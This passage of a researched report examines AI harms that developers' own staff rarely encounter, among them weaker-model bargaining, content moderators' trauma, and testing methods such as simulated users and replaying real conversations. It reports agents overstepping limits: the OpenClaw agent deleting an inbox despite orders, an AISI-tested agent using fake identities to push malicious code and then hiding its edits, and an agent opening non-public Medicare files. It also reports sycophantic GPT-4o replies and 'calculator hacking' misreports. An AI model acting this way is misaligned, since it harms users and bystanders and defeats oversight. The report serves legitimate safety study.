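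The four authors, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, expect agents to strengthen such attachments. An agent could, for example, buy its user a birthday present or accompany the user to a graduation through smart glasses. An agent could also make a delusion more harmful by sending the emails or spending the money that a chatbot could only discuss. These predictions are reasonable, but no one has measured how often either happens.

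AI companies do not employ 13-year-olds, so no one on their staff encounters these failures as a minor. Adult employees can have a crisis. If 5,000 employees resembled ChatGPT's users, three or four of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The real number is probably lower, since people who are seriously ill are less likely to be working. The employer would also be unlikely to hear of these cases, because few people would report their own delusion to the team that builds the product, and someone having one may not recognise it.

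### Bargaining with a cheaper model

Anthropic has tested on its own staff what happens to people whose agents run on a weaker model. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the test, a week-long market that Anthropic held for 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about belongings they wanted to sell and things they might buy, and each had $100 to spend. Agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees they represented.

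The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants did not know how the versions differed.

Haiku was worse at bargaining. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so a participant with the weaker model lost roughly an eighth of the price. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

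Yet people with Haiku did not rate their deals as less fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Only one of the four versions led to real trades, and all its agents used Opus, so the worse bargains were never carried out and no employee actually sold a bike for $38. The participants rated imaginary deals with colleagues, and might have studied the prices more carefully if they had stood to lose money.

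The evidence that people failed to notice is also weaker than the evidence that they got worse prices. Twenty-eight participants had Haiku in one of the mixed versions and Opus in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank their results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split is consistent with no overall preference, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one. If 65 percent of people in general preferred Opus's results, a comparison of 28 people would be statistically significant by the usual standard only about 30 percent of the time. The participants may also have cared more about which goods they received than about a few dollars.

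Even so, they saw their results from all four versions before ranking them, an advantage ordinary customers lack. A customer who buys a bike through an agent sees one price and can't know that a better agent would have paid less.

Cheaper models have other weaknesses. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, security flaws returned in 39.5 percent of runs with the weakest of three GPT-5.6 models, 25.7 percent with the middle one and 26.2 percent with the strongest, so paying for the best model does not always improve safety. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, persistent attackers misled Haiku 4.5 more than twice as often as Sonnet 5, although Haiku is also the older model.

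Staff who use the newest models all day will rarely experience these disadvantages. They may face the bargaining problem later, because it depends on the gap in ability between the two sides' agents. An Anthropic employee using Claude would be at a disadvantage if she bargained with someone using another company's model that had overtaken it.

### Languages, local websites and public services

Researchers know less about how agents fail in languages and on websites that staff seldom use. In *MAPS*, Hofman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 agent tasks from English into 11 other languages. The agents generally performed worse and were less secure in those languages, by an amount that varied with the task. This is good evidence that English tests can overstate how well agents perform in other languages, but it does not show how many people have lost money or missed a deadline because of these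 weaknesses.

Developers publish little safety information about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covered 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. It found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four agents. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a company has tested its agent in Bengali or on a town council's website.

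Staff can be just as unfamiliar with a customer's circumstances. Gabriel and colleagues recall that in November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted fare for bereaved travellers. A tribunal ruled in February 2024 that the airline had to honour it. The chatbot answered questions and did not book flights, but an agent could easily make the same mistake. An employee using the agent to plan a holiday would be unlikely to discover it, because the error concerned fares for people travelling after a death.

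Staff are even less likely to need public services for people on low incomes. An agent might misread a question about household income on a housing benefit form, and the applicant could lose weeks of payments before anyone corrected the error. A well-paid engineer could not claim the benefit, so she would have no reason to fill in the form for herself, though she might fill it in for her mother.

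Staff also rarely meet agent failures that involve foreign languages or services. AI companies employ people from many countries, and some of them write to relatives in Bengali or renew a passport on a foreign government's website. They will meet some of these failures, but too rarely to learn which languages or services have the most.

### The Meta director's inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she wrote on X that OpenClaw, an agent made outside Meta that runs on the user's own computer, had deleted her email. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware. It began deleting messages anyway. She told it twice to stop, then ran to the computer and shut it down by hand.

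Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Fortune, 2026) that Yue lost her entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. All three accounts appear to rest on Yue's own posts. She had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, so the incident probably happened, but its extent is uncertain.

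Goldman reports that before this, Yue had used the agent safely on a test inbox for weeks. Yue explained that her real inbox was so much larger that the agent had to condense its record of their conversation, and it lost her instruction in the process. The test therefore lacked the condition that caused the failure, as did the test by the engineers whose sample circuit boards were all green, though in this case the tester was also the user.

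Yue's case shows that employees of AI companies do suffer failures of consumer products, and that knowing a lot about AI does not always prevent them. It is less clear what a producer would have learned from it. Yue was a customer of OpenClaw, and she noticed the problem because her inbox was being emptied, which is hard to miss. If an agent had archived one important message from her bank without notifying her, she might not have noticed for months.

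### Where "never" holds

Any employee can recreate most of the conditions in which these failures occur. She can switch to the free plan, shop with an agent in her own account, or write to it in her first language. Anthropic chose such a condition for its staff in Project Deal. Staff rarely meet these failures because of habit and small numbers, and they could meet them more often if they changed their habits.

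Through their families, staff also encounter conditions they cannot experience themselves. An engineer may notice that his 14-year-old daughter talks to an agent late every night. But a case close to the company does not always lead to a discovery. A Grünenthal employee had a child injured by thalidomide, and the birth did not lead the company to discover the harm. The engineer might likewise see his daughter's withdrawal as ordinary adolescence, and he would have no other families to compare with his own.

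Lack of skill is different because people cannot give up what they know. Fritz Hager, the physicist at the Tyler hospital, practised until he could type fast enough to reproduce the Therac-25's fault, but an experienced programmer cannot practise being unable to read code. She can avoid reading it, but she still knows that a log-in page needs a password check, and she would probably notice if hers let her in without a password.

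An employee who is skilled in a subject may never meet the agent failures that affect people without that skill, but this isn't true of a whole company. It also employs people who cannot program, and its programmers may be unable to check an agent's advice about a pension or a rash. However, none of the staff are children, and when they were, no agent could have kept them company.

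## Workers and bystanders who did not choose the AI system

Someone who builds a website with an agent has chosen to use it, but other people deal with AI systems because their employer tells them to or because someone else's agent has reached their work or records. The closest counterparts of the dial painters are the people who sort and label training data for AI systems.

### Labelling and moderating

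Data labellers add descriptions to the text, images or videos that developers use to train AI systems. Content moderators decide whether posts flagged by users or software break a platform's rules. The jobs overlap because moderators' decisions also serve as training data for automated filters. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Content Exposure* that Sama, an outsourcing company, began moderating Facebook for African markets in 2019. Its workers in Kenya later labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT safer. Most research on psychological injury concerns social media moderators, so it applies less directly to people who label text for a chatbot.

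Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Many of the posts are harmless spam. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators for *I've Seen Enough*, seeking them through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. About two-thirds had to view physical or sexual abuse of children, and a similar share had to view terrorism.

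*Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as developers automate routine labelling, they leave people with more of the sensitive material, such as hate speech and descriptions of trauma. A labeller could therefore handle fewer items than before but find a larger share of them disturbing.

Pay for labellers and moderators varies widely. *Queering the Audits* (2026) cites the journalist Billy Perrigo's 2023 report that Kenyan labellers earned less than $2 an hour. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage. Both statements can be true if that minimum is very low. In the survey by Gauthier and colleagues, 79 percent of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less. Of the 19 moderators the researchers studied near Seattle, 58 percent earned at least $90,000.

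Contracts can also make the work hard to refuse. Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that recruiters had advertised some of the jobs as "customer service" or "translation", and that the training videos were much milder than those on the job. Many had moved to another country before they learned what the work was. Their employers often let their work permits expire, which left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. Non-disclosure agreements prevented them from describing the work to friends or outside counsellors. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, many workers also face close surveillance and lose wages when they miss their targets.

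### Surveys of moderators' mental health

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, most of whom had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok. Participants answered ten standard questions about psychological distress in the past week. Fifty-five percent scored in the severe or moderate-to-severe range. The average score was 21.9, compared with 10.7 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators in other regions.

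The difference is probably too large to be chance, but researchers recruited the two groups differently. The African moderators responded to flyers in moderators' own online groups, where people with complaints may be especially active. The earlier researchers recruited from a technology company's pool of moderators, who may have been healthier or more cautious about what they reported. These biases would make the two averages differ even if moderators everywhere were equally distressed.

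Former moderators were more distressed than current ones. Among TikTok moderators, 47 percent of the 34 former ones had severe or moderate-to-severe distress, compared with 32 percent of the 44 current ones. Some former moderators said their symptoms grew worse after they left, when they no longer had the habits that helped them cope at work. But people who are already ill are more likely to leave, and losing a job is distressing in itself. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower for distress than those who had not.

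Gauthier and colleagues used more detailed questionnaires with 166 international moderators. Of these, 26 percent scored above the usual cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which memories of a terrible event keep returning and disrupt a person's life. Nearly half scored above the cut-off for depression.

A high score on a questionnaire does not establish that someone has PTSD. Near Seattle, the researchers also had trained interviewers assess the 19 moderators. Five had passed the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but the interviewers found that only one currently had it. If questionnaires overstate PTSD as much elsewhere, considerably fewer moderators have it than pass the cut-off in surveys, although five people are too few to estimate the correction reliably.

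The Seattle study also included 26 labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. Their incomes and employers were similar to the moderators', which makes them a better comparison than the general public. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, such as depression, and none of the comparison group did. Seventeen of the moderators reported at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach trouble, compared with half of the comparison group. But 38 percent of the comparison group reported hazardous drinking, compared with 11 percent of the moderators.

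Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the comparison workers', but the gap partly reflects the method. The interviewers scored symptoms only in people they judged to have had a qualifying trauma. Only one of the 26 comparison workers met that condition, so the other 25 apparently counted as zero. On the questionnaires, the two groups did not differ significantly in PTSD or depression. Three months later, the interviewers no longer found a difference in depression. No one had examined the moderators before they started the job, so some may already have been unwell. Gauthier and colleagues state that their study does not show that moderation caused the illness.

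### Amount of exposure and working conditions

If disturbing material causes the harm, people who see more of it should generally be worse off. An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found that moderators who saw distressing content more often did tend to be worse off, and Abdelkadir and colleagues found the same. On their seven-step scale, from rare exposure to exposure many times a day, each step added 0.9 points of distress. The most exposed moderators would score about 5 points higher than the least exposed if nothing else about them differed.

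Gauthier and colleagues found no clear relationship with the number of hours a day spent on distressing material. Most of their participants spent four hours or less, perhaps because employers had capped the time, and a relationship is hard to detect when everyone's exposure is similar. Hours are also a crude measure, because an hour of nude photographs counts the same as an hour of torture videos.

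Working conditions seem to matter about as much as the content. In both groups that Gauthier and colleagues studied, moderators who thought their employer cared little about their wellbeing tended to be more depressed. In Africa, one moderator calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 of the more than 200 people on a shift. Others avoided the therapists because what they said in private had reached their managers.

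Individual coping techniques are a poor substitute for better conditions. Some online guides advise people who view traumatic images to picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. *No evidence of protection* (2026) describes an experiment in which this technique did not reduce psychological harm among 202 people recruited online to simulate moderation work. Professional moderators might respond differently after months of practice, but nobody has shown that the technique helps them.

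### Court cases in Spain and Kenya

The clearest legal finding concerns a man who moderated Facebook and Instagram in Barcelona for CCC Barcelona Digital Services, a Meta contractor. He started in September 2018 and did well, so the company soon moved him to its "high priority" queue, which included beheadings, suicides and torture. Within eight months he was on sick leave with panic attacks and a severe fear of death. Onda Cero's *Sentencia pionera contra Facebook* reports that he never returned to the job.

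A Spanish court found that work stress was the only cause of a worker's illness, which made it a workplace injury under Spanish law. The company had argued that he had an ordinary illness, and pointed out that he had received psychological help as a minor. Labour inspectors had already begun penalty proceedings in 2021, saying the company knew of its workers' psychological problems and had taken no action.

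A higher court in Catalonia upheld the judgment, and in March 2026 Spain's Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal. Telecinco's *El trabajo de moderar contenido en redes sociales puede causar daños psíquicos* (2026) reports that the judges said reviewing the evidence was not their job. The finding that the images had made him ill therefore rests on the evidence about one man, including conflicting expert evidence from the two sides. Some news reports nevertheless described the refusal as the Supreme Court's own recognition of that finding.

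The lower court blamed the pace of work, the workload and the need to hide emotions as well as the images, according to Igartua Miró (2024) in *Síndrome de burnout de moderador de contenidos en línea*, a commentary on what appears to be the same judgment. An employer who blurred the images but kept the same pace might still make some workers ill.

More than 700 former moderators in Barcelona are suing Meta and Telus, the contractor's parent company, for €100,000, apparently each, according to laSexta's *Se suicida una exmoderadora de Facebook en Barcelona que sufría estrés postraumático*. In a separate criminal complaint, 29 moderators allege that they worked eight-hour shifts with five minutes of rest an hour, Europa Press' *El TS establece una relación entre el trabajo de moderador de redes* reports.

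Former Facebook moderators in Kenya have been suing Meta and its former contractor Sama since 2022, and the court has not yet decided whether the work injured them. Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that about 200 of them are seeking $1.6 billion, or roughly $8 million each. Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support, and Meta says it requires contractors to provide trained practitioners on site. A recent ruling, which allAfrica's *Kenya* describes as a victory for the moderators, mainly required a Meta director to answer questions about her written evidence. The case returned to court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026).

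An earlier Kenyan decision may matter more to other workers. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya by people its contractors employed. If outsourcing had protected Meta from such claims, the moderators could have sued only the contractors.

### A researcher who reads a few samples

Researchers at AI companies also look at disturbing material. One might read 50 excerpts, for example, to check whether labellers have applied a definition consistently. Marta Vizcaíno, a forensic psychologist who has assessed about 150 moderators, told Onda Cero's *Veien fins a 200 vídeos traumàtics al dia* (2026) that some watched around 200 traumatic videos in a day. At that rate, a moderator would watch 50 in about two hours of an eight-hour shift, and 44,000 in a year of 220 working days. The moderators she assessed probably had unusually bad experiences, but even a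 tenth of that yearly total is far more than 50.

Researchers and moderators are exposed to the material in the same way, but in different amounts and settings. Researchers know roughly what to expect, can stop for the day, and can discuss the material with colleagues. Moderators may have to decide on the next video within seconds, under an agreement not to talk about it. In the international survey by Gauthier and colleagues, moderators who had told fewer people about their work had more symptoms of PTSD and depression. Keeping silent may worsen the symptoms, or people may talk less when they are unwell.

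A researcher who feels fine after reading the samples has learned little about the risk to moderators, just as Herman Schlundt learned little about the risk to dial painters when he swallowed radium for a short time.

Some AI company staff do have a similar exposure. Red-teamers try to make an AI system produce harmful output, and record what they see, so that developers can prevent it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that in 2024 four red-teamers from Meta asked a conference audience to "be kind to your red teams". If red-teamers become distressed, their employer hears about it from colleagues with some influence. The company may then improve conditions for its own red team but not for its contractors' workers, much as the Bureau of Standards gave electric fans to its own radium staff.

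### Employees who answer for an agent

An office worker who must approve an agent's output may see nothing disturbing, but she takes responsibility for work she has no time to check. Suppose an agent drafts 300 letters a day for an insurance clerk to approve, and checking one properly takes four minutes. In a day of seven and a half hours, she can check 112. If 1 percent of the letters contain a serious mistake, she will approve about two serious mistakes a day under her own name, in letters she hasn't read.

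Engineers at AI companies also approve agents' work, but they can usually test it and often decide how much work to give the agent. The clerk's employer sets her quota, perhaps assuming that approving a letter takes a few seconds.

Having a person approve the work helps less than it seems to, because people tend to follow automated suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 percent. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the experiment shows how strongly people follow mistakes, not how often they would encounter them. It also didn't involve agents, but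 a clerk with 90 seconds for each letter has less chance to disagree than a radiologist studying a single image.

Checking may also take longer. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, reported in 2025 that code reviews took 91 percent longer on teams that used AI heavily. Those teams also completed more changes, so reviewers had more to read. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the delay, and the company has an interest in selling a remedy.

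When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person using or supervising it. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports that people judging imagined accidents in cars controlled jointly by a human and a computer blamed the human more, even when both had made an error. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the employee in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at a phone, so she was at fault, but she had not designed the system, which required a person to watch the road for hours with almost nothing to do.

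Researchers have measured much less about workers who take orders from an agent. Moderators' jobs give some idea of such work, since software already assigns their videos and tracks how much of the time they are using it. One moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that after finishing all the videos in his queue, he had to keep refreshing the empty screen so his usage rate would not fall. A human supervisor could see that he had done the work, but an agent that rated him by usage might mark him down for finishing early, and he would have no way of knowing which number to dispute.

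### Bystanders who met an agent

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. People who rely on Medicare had no part in the agent's task and could not have kept it out by changing settings on their own computers. Any harm to them would depend on what the files contained and where the contents went afterwards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published a much fuller account of a case of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. To measure the agents' full capabilities, the testers gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

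In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for an open-source project. It looked up the people who maintained the project, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

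AISI found no resulting harm and gives several reasons for caution. It tested these models in a configuration that the public cannot buy. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in runs without this mistake. The investigators could not tell whether the agent treated the people it wrote to as real or as part of the exercise.

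Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single early failure could therefore have led to several of the others, so one in five is not a reliable estimate of how often the model takes such actions.

The maintainer was a bystander who ended up doing a safety check for the test. Testers at AISI knew that agents were at work and could stop them, and they stopped them within an hour of discovering the problem. The maintainer could see only a proposed change and some unfamiliar accounts. A tired volunteer might have accepted the code, and everyone who then installed the software would also have been a bystander.

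### How far the comparison with dial painters holds

The moderators who moved country for a job that nobody had described honestly are the most like the dial painters in their lack of choice. They could resign, as the painters could, but an expired permit and an empty bank account made this difficult. Well-paid moderators near Seattle are less like the painters because they could probably find other work more easily. The open-source maintainer never accepted any job with an agent, so had even less choice than a dial painter about encountering the technology, but could end the encounter by rejecting the code.

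Moderators lacked information in some of the same ways the painters did. Sama's and Telus's workers signed agreements that kept them quiet, and U.S. Radium tried to stop publication of Drinker's report. African moderators complained that counsellors told managers what they had said in confidence. Grace Fryer similarly discovered that Frederick Flinn, who had examined her, was U.S. Radium's paid consultant. But unlike the painters, who could not feel radium entering their bones, moderators could tell that a video of a killing was disturbing.

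Moderators' exposure also differs from the producers'. Radium painters differed from most chemists in the route of exposure, because they swallowed the radium. Moderators and AI researchers are both exposed through a screen, but moderators see much more, just as Eben Byers drank much more Radithor than people who drank a single case. An AI company could therefore learn something from its own staff's distress, if it accounted for how few samples they had seen.

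Delay is much less of a problem for moderators than it was for the radium painters. The painters' bone cancers took years or decades to appear, but the Barcelona moderator was on sick leave within eight months. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes a former science teacher who began to see his friends' faces in the shadows after a few weeks at Sama. Employers can therefore notice the harm while people still work for them. The industry is too young for anyone to know what happens to moderators over thirty years.

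A disturbing video also leaves nothing in the body that a physicist can measure. Martland could detect radon in a painter's breath years after she had stopped work, but a psychologist has to rely on what the moderator reports, and the Seattle study shows how much the results of a questionnaire and an interview can differ. Employers may have better records of exposure than any dial factory kept, since their software tracks what moderators do all day. Researchers could use those records to compare people by the number and type of videos they had seen, but the records belong to the companies that the moderators are suing.

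Cause is also harder to prove because depression is common, whereas bone sarcoma is so rare that a few cases among workers from one factory stood out. Gauthier and colleagues cite surveys in which up to 10 percent of the general population had depression in a given year, so two cases in an office of 20 moderators would not be unusual. Researchers need large groups and a fair comparison to detect an increase, and even then they cannot tell which of the depressed moderators would have been well in another job.

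Cause is sometimes easier to prove when an AI agent harms a bystander, because software can record every step the agent takes. AISI's investigators could read the records of all 122 runs and match each false identity to the agent that created it. But the agent's operator holds those records, so the maintainer could not have used them to find out who was behind the accounts.

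## How producers can find harms outside their own use

Widukind Lenz discovered what thalidomide did to embryos by asking mothers what they had taken. AI companies can also learn of harms their staff have not suffered. They can hire outside testers, simulate users, release products in stages, monitor how people use them, collect complaints and follow users for years. If these methods worked well enough, it would matter little that staff use agents differently from the public. But in April 2025 OpenAI used several of them on a ChatGPT update and still released it with a serious fault.

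### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them. Another user reported that after an hour it was calling them a divine messenger.

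The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change used a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so this reward can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

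Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are standard sets of questions and tasks, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model, judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Expert testers inside the company talked to the model too, and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

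No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Ordinary use had exposed the fault within three days, but by then OpenAI had released the update to everyone. According to Georgetown Law, the company estimated at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

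The A/B test included real users, so it probably covered a wider range of people and conversations than the staff's own use did. It failed largely because it measured whether people liked the replies. Someone whose delusion ChatGPT has just confirmed may well give it a thumbs-up. In an earlier statement that Georgetown Law quotes, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

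This case does not fit well with the argument that producers trust their own experience too much. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed something, and the company overruled them because the public's response was good. But even these testers, who were looking for faults, unlike employees who use ChatGPT for work, did not identify the harm. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Its tests had not kept up with this change.

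OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, invite volunteers to try some updates early, and announce even small changes. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. It also asked whether OpenAI had told users who received sycophantic replies that the replies were faulty.

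### Outside testers

Outside testers can reveal harms that depend on skills, languages or circumstances a company's staff do not share, but only if the testers differ from the staff in those ways. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as bringing specialised knowledge. A biology expert can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but is a poor substitute for a shop owner who cannot read code, so the company would have to recruit shop owners too.

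Even then, a test lasts an hour or two, and the tester usually has nothing at stake. It won't show what happens to a lonely person over six months, or how carefully someone checks an agent spending their own savings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the test's specific settings.

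### Simulated users

Developers often replace human testers with a second AI model that plays the customer, because it can hold thousands of conversations cheaply. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely these simulated users resemble people. It compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, using the same agent.

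They then scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled the human participants. The score is the average of six measures, which cover style, how the user gives information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how the user rates it. The best simulator scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7.

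The simulated customers were too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in up to 77.8 percent of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6 percent with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's, and only 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent. Simulators tended to give an order number and full name at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. Better models were not reliably better at imitating people. In a small experiment, telling a simulator about these differences lowered its overall score.

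In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulators represent some people worse than others. They chose 18 shopping tasks that an agent running on GPT-4o had completed with a simulated user 50 percent of the time on average. With real speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time. These averages are close because errors in both directions offset each other. At each level of difficulty, the simulated and real success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points on average.

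For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, and the average error was 20.3 points. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 33.4 percent compared with 52.1, though the lower figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the error may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. The hardest tasks were those the agent had failed in all five trial runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task would fail all five about a third of the time. The agent was also old by 2026. The people in both studies were playing customers too, so neither study measured how people behave when the order is their own.

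Simulation is best at revealing harms that depend on the amount of use, because a developer can simulate far more conversations than its staff will ever have. The developer can also vary the setting, but only in ways that someone thinks to specify. The engineers whose sample circuit boards were all green would probably have simulated green boards. Simulation reveals little about users' susceptibility to harm, because a simulated user can't become lonely or lose money.

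### Replaying real conversations

A company can test a new product against records of how customers used an earlier one, instead of imagining how they might use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a real conversation with an existing model, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use these counts to predict how the model will behave after release. Once it is released, they compare the prediction with what happened.

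When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, replays were right 92 percent of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts 54 percent. Replays were also harder for models to identify as tests than standard evaluations were. A detector based on GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9 percent of standard evaluations as tests but only about 5 percent of real conversations, and its rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

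For GPT-5.4, the replay predictions were only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test system and the real one.

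Replays can reveal failures in the tasks and settings in which customers use ChatGPT, including many that the staff would never think of. They are likely to miss rare failures, since a million replayed conversations have only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Each replay also regenerates only a single reply, so replays cannot show how months of replies affect a person.

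Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. Using about 120,000 Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When that model had enough background information, an AI judge could not tell the imitated sessions from real ones. But all the real sessions came from OpenAI employees. They suited one of the researchers' aims, which was to predict failures inside the company. To find failures that depend on how the public uses agents, the method would need the public's sessions.

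### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a small share of its users and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. Because real people are using the product, this can reveal harms that arise under conditions nobody thought to test. It also limits the damage. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, releasing it to all 500 million of ChatGPT's weekly users would harm 5,000 people, while releasing it to 1 percent of them would harm 50.

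The other 4,950 avoid the harm only if the company recognises what has happened to the 50 before it moves to the next stage. That is realistic for a deleted inbox, but much less so for a harm that appears long afterwards. If Grünenthal had sold thalidomide in one town and waited three months, it would have seen no injured children, because none would have been born yet.

Staging also means that someone is harmed first. Volunteers for an early version have at least agreed to take a risk, but they tend to be keen and confident users, so they may not meet the failures that affect everyone else. A random sample is more informative, but its members may not know they are in a test. With either method, bystanders can be harmed without having agreed to the risk. Releasing an untested change to everyone at once would still be worse, so these problems are reasons to start small and compensate people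 who are harmed.

### Usage monitoring and privacy

Monitoring can show which tasks people give an agent, how often they use it and what they let it do without approval, but it usually shows much less about the consequences. The record of a coding session may end with a working website, and a thief may copy the site's customer list months later. Monitoring can also cover many people without following any of them for long. Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each.

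People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so monitoring threatens their privacy. Companies can reduce the threat by having software read the conversations and reporting only totals. Williams and colleagues did this, and used only chats from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and "temporary" chats. Someone with an embarrassing problem may well choose a temporary chat, so these protections probably hide some of the most personal uses.

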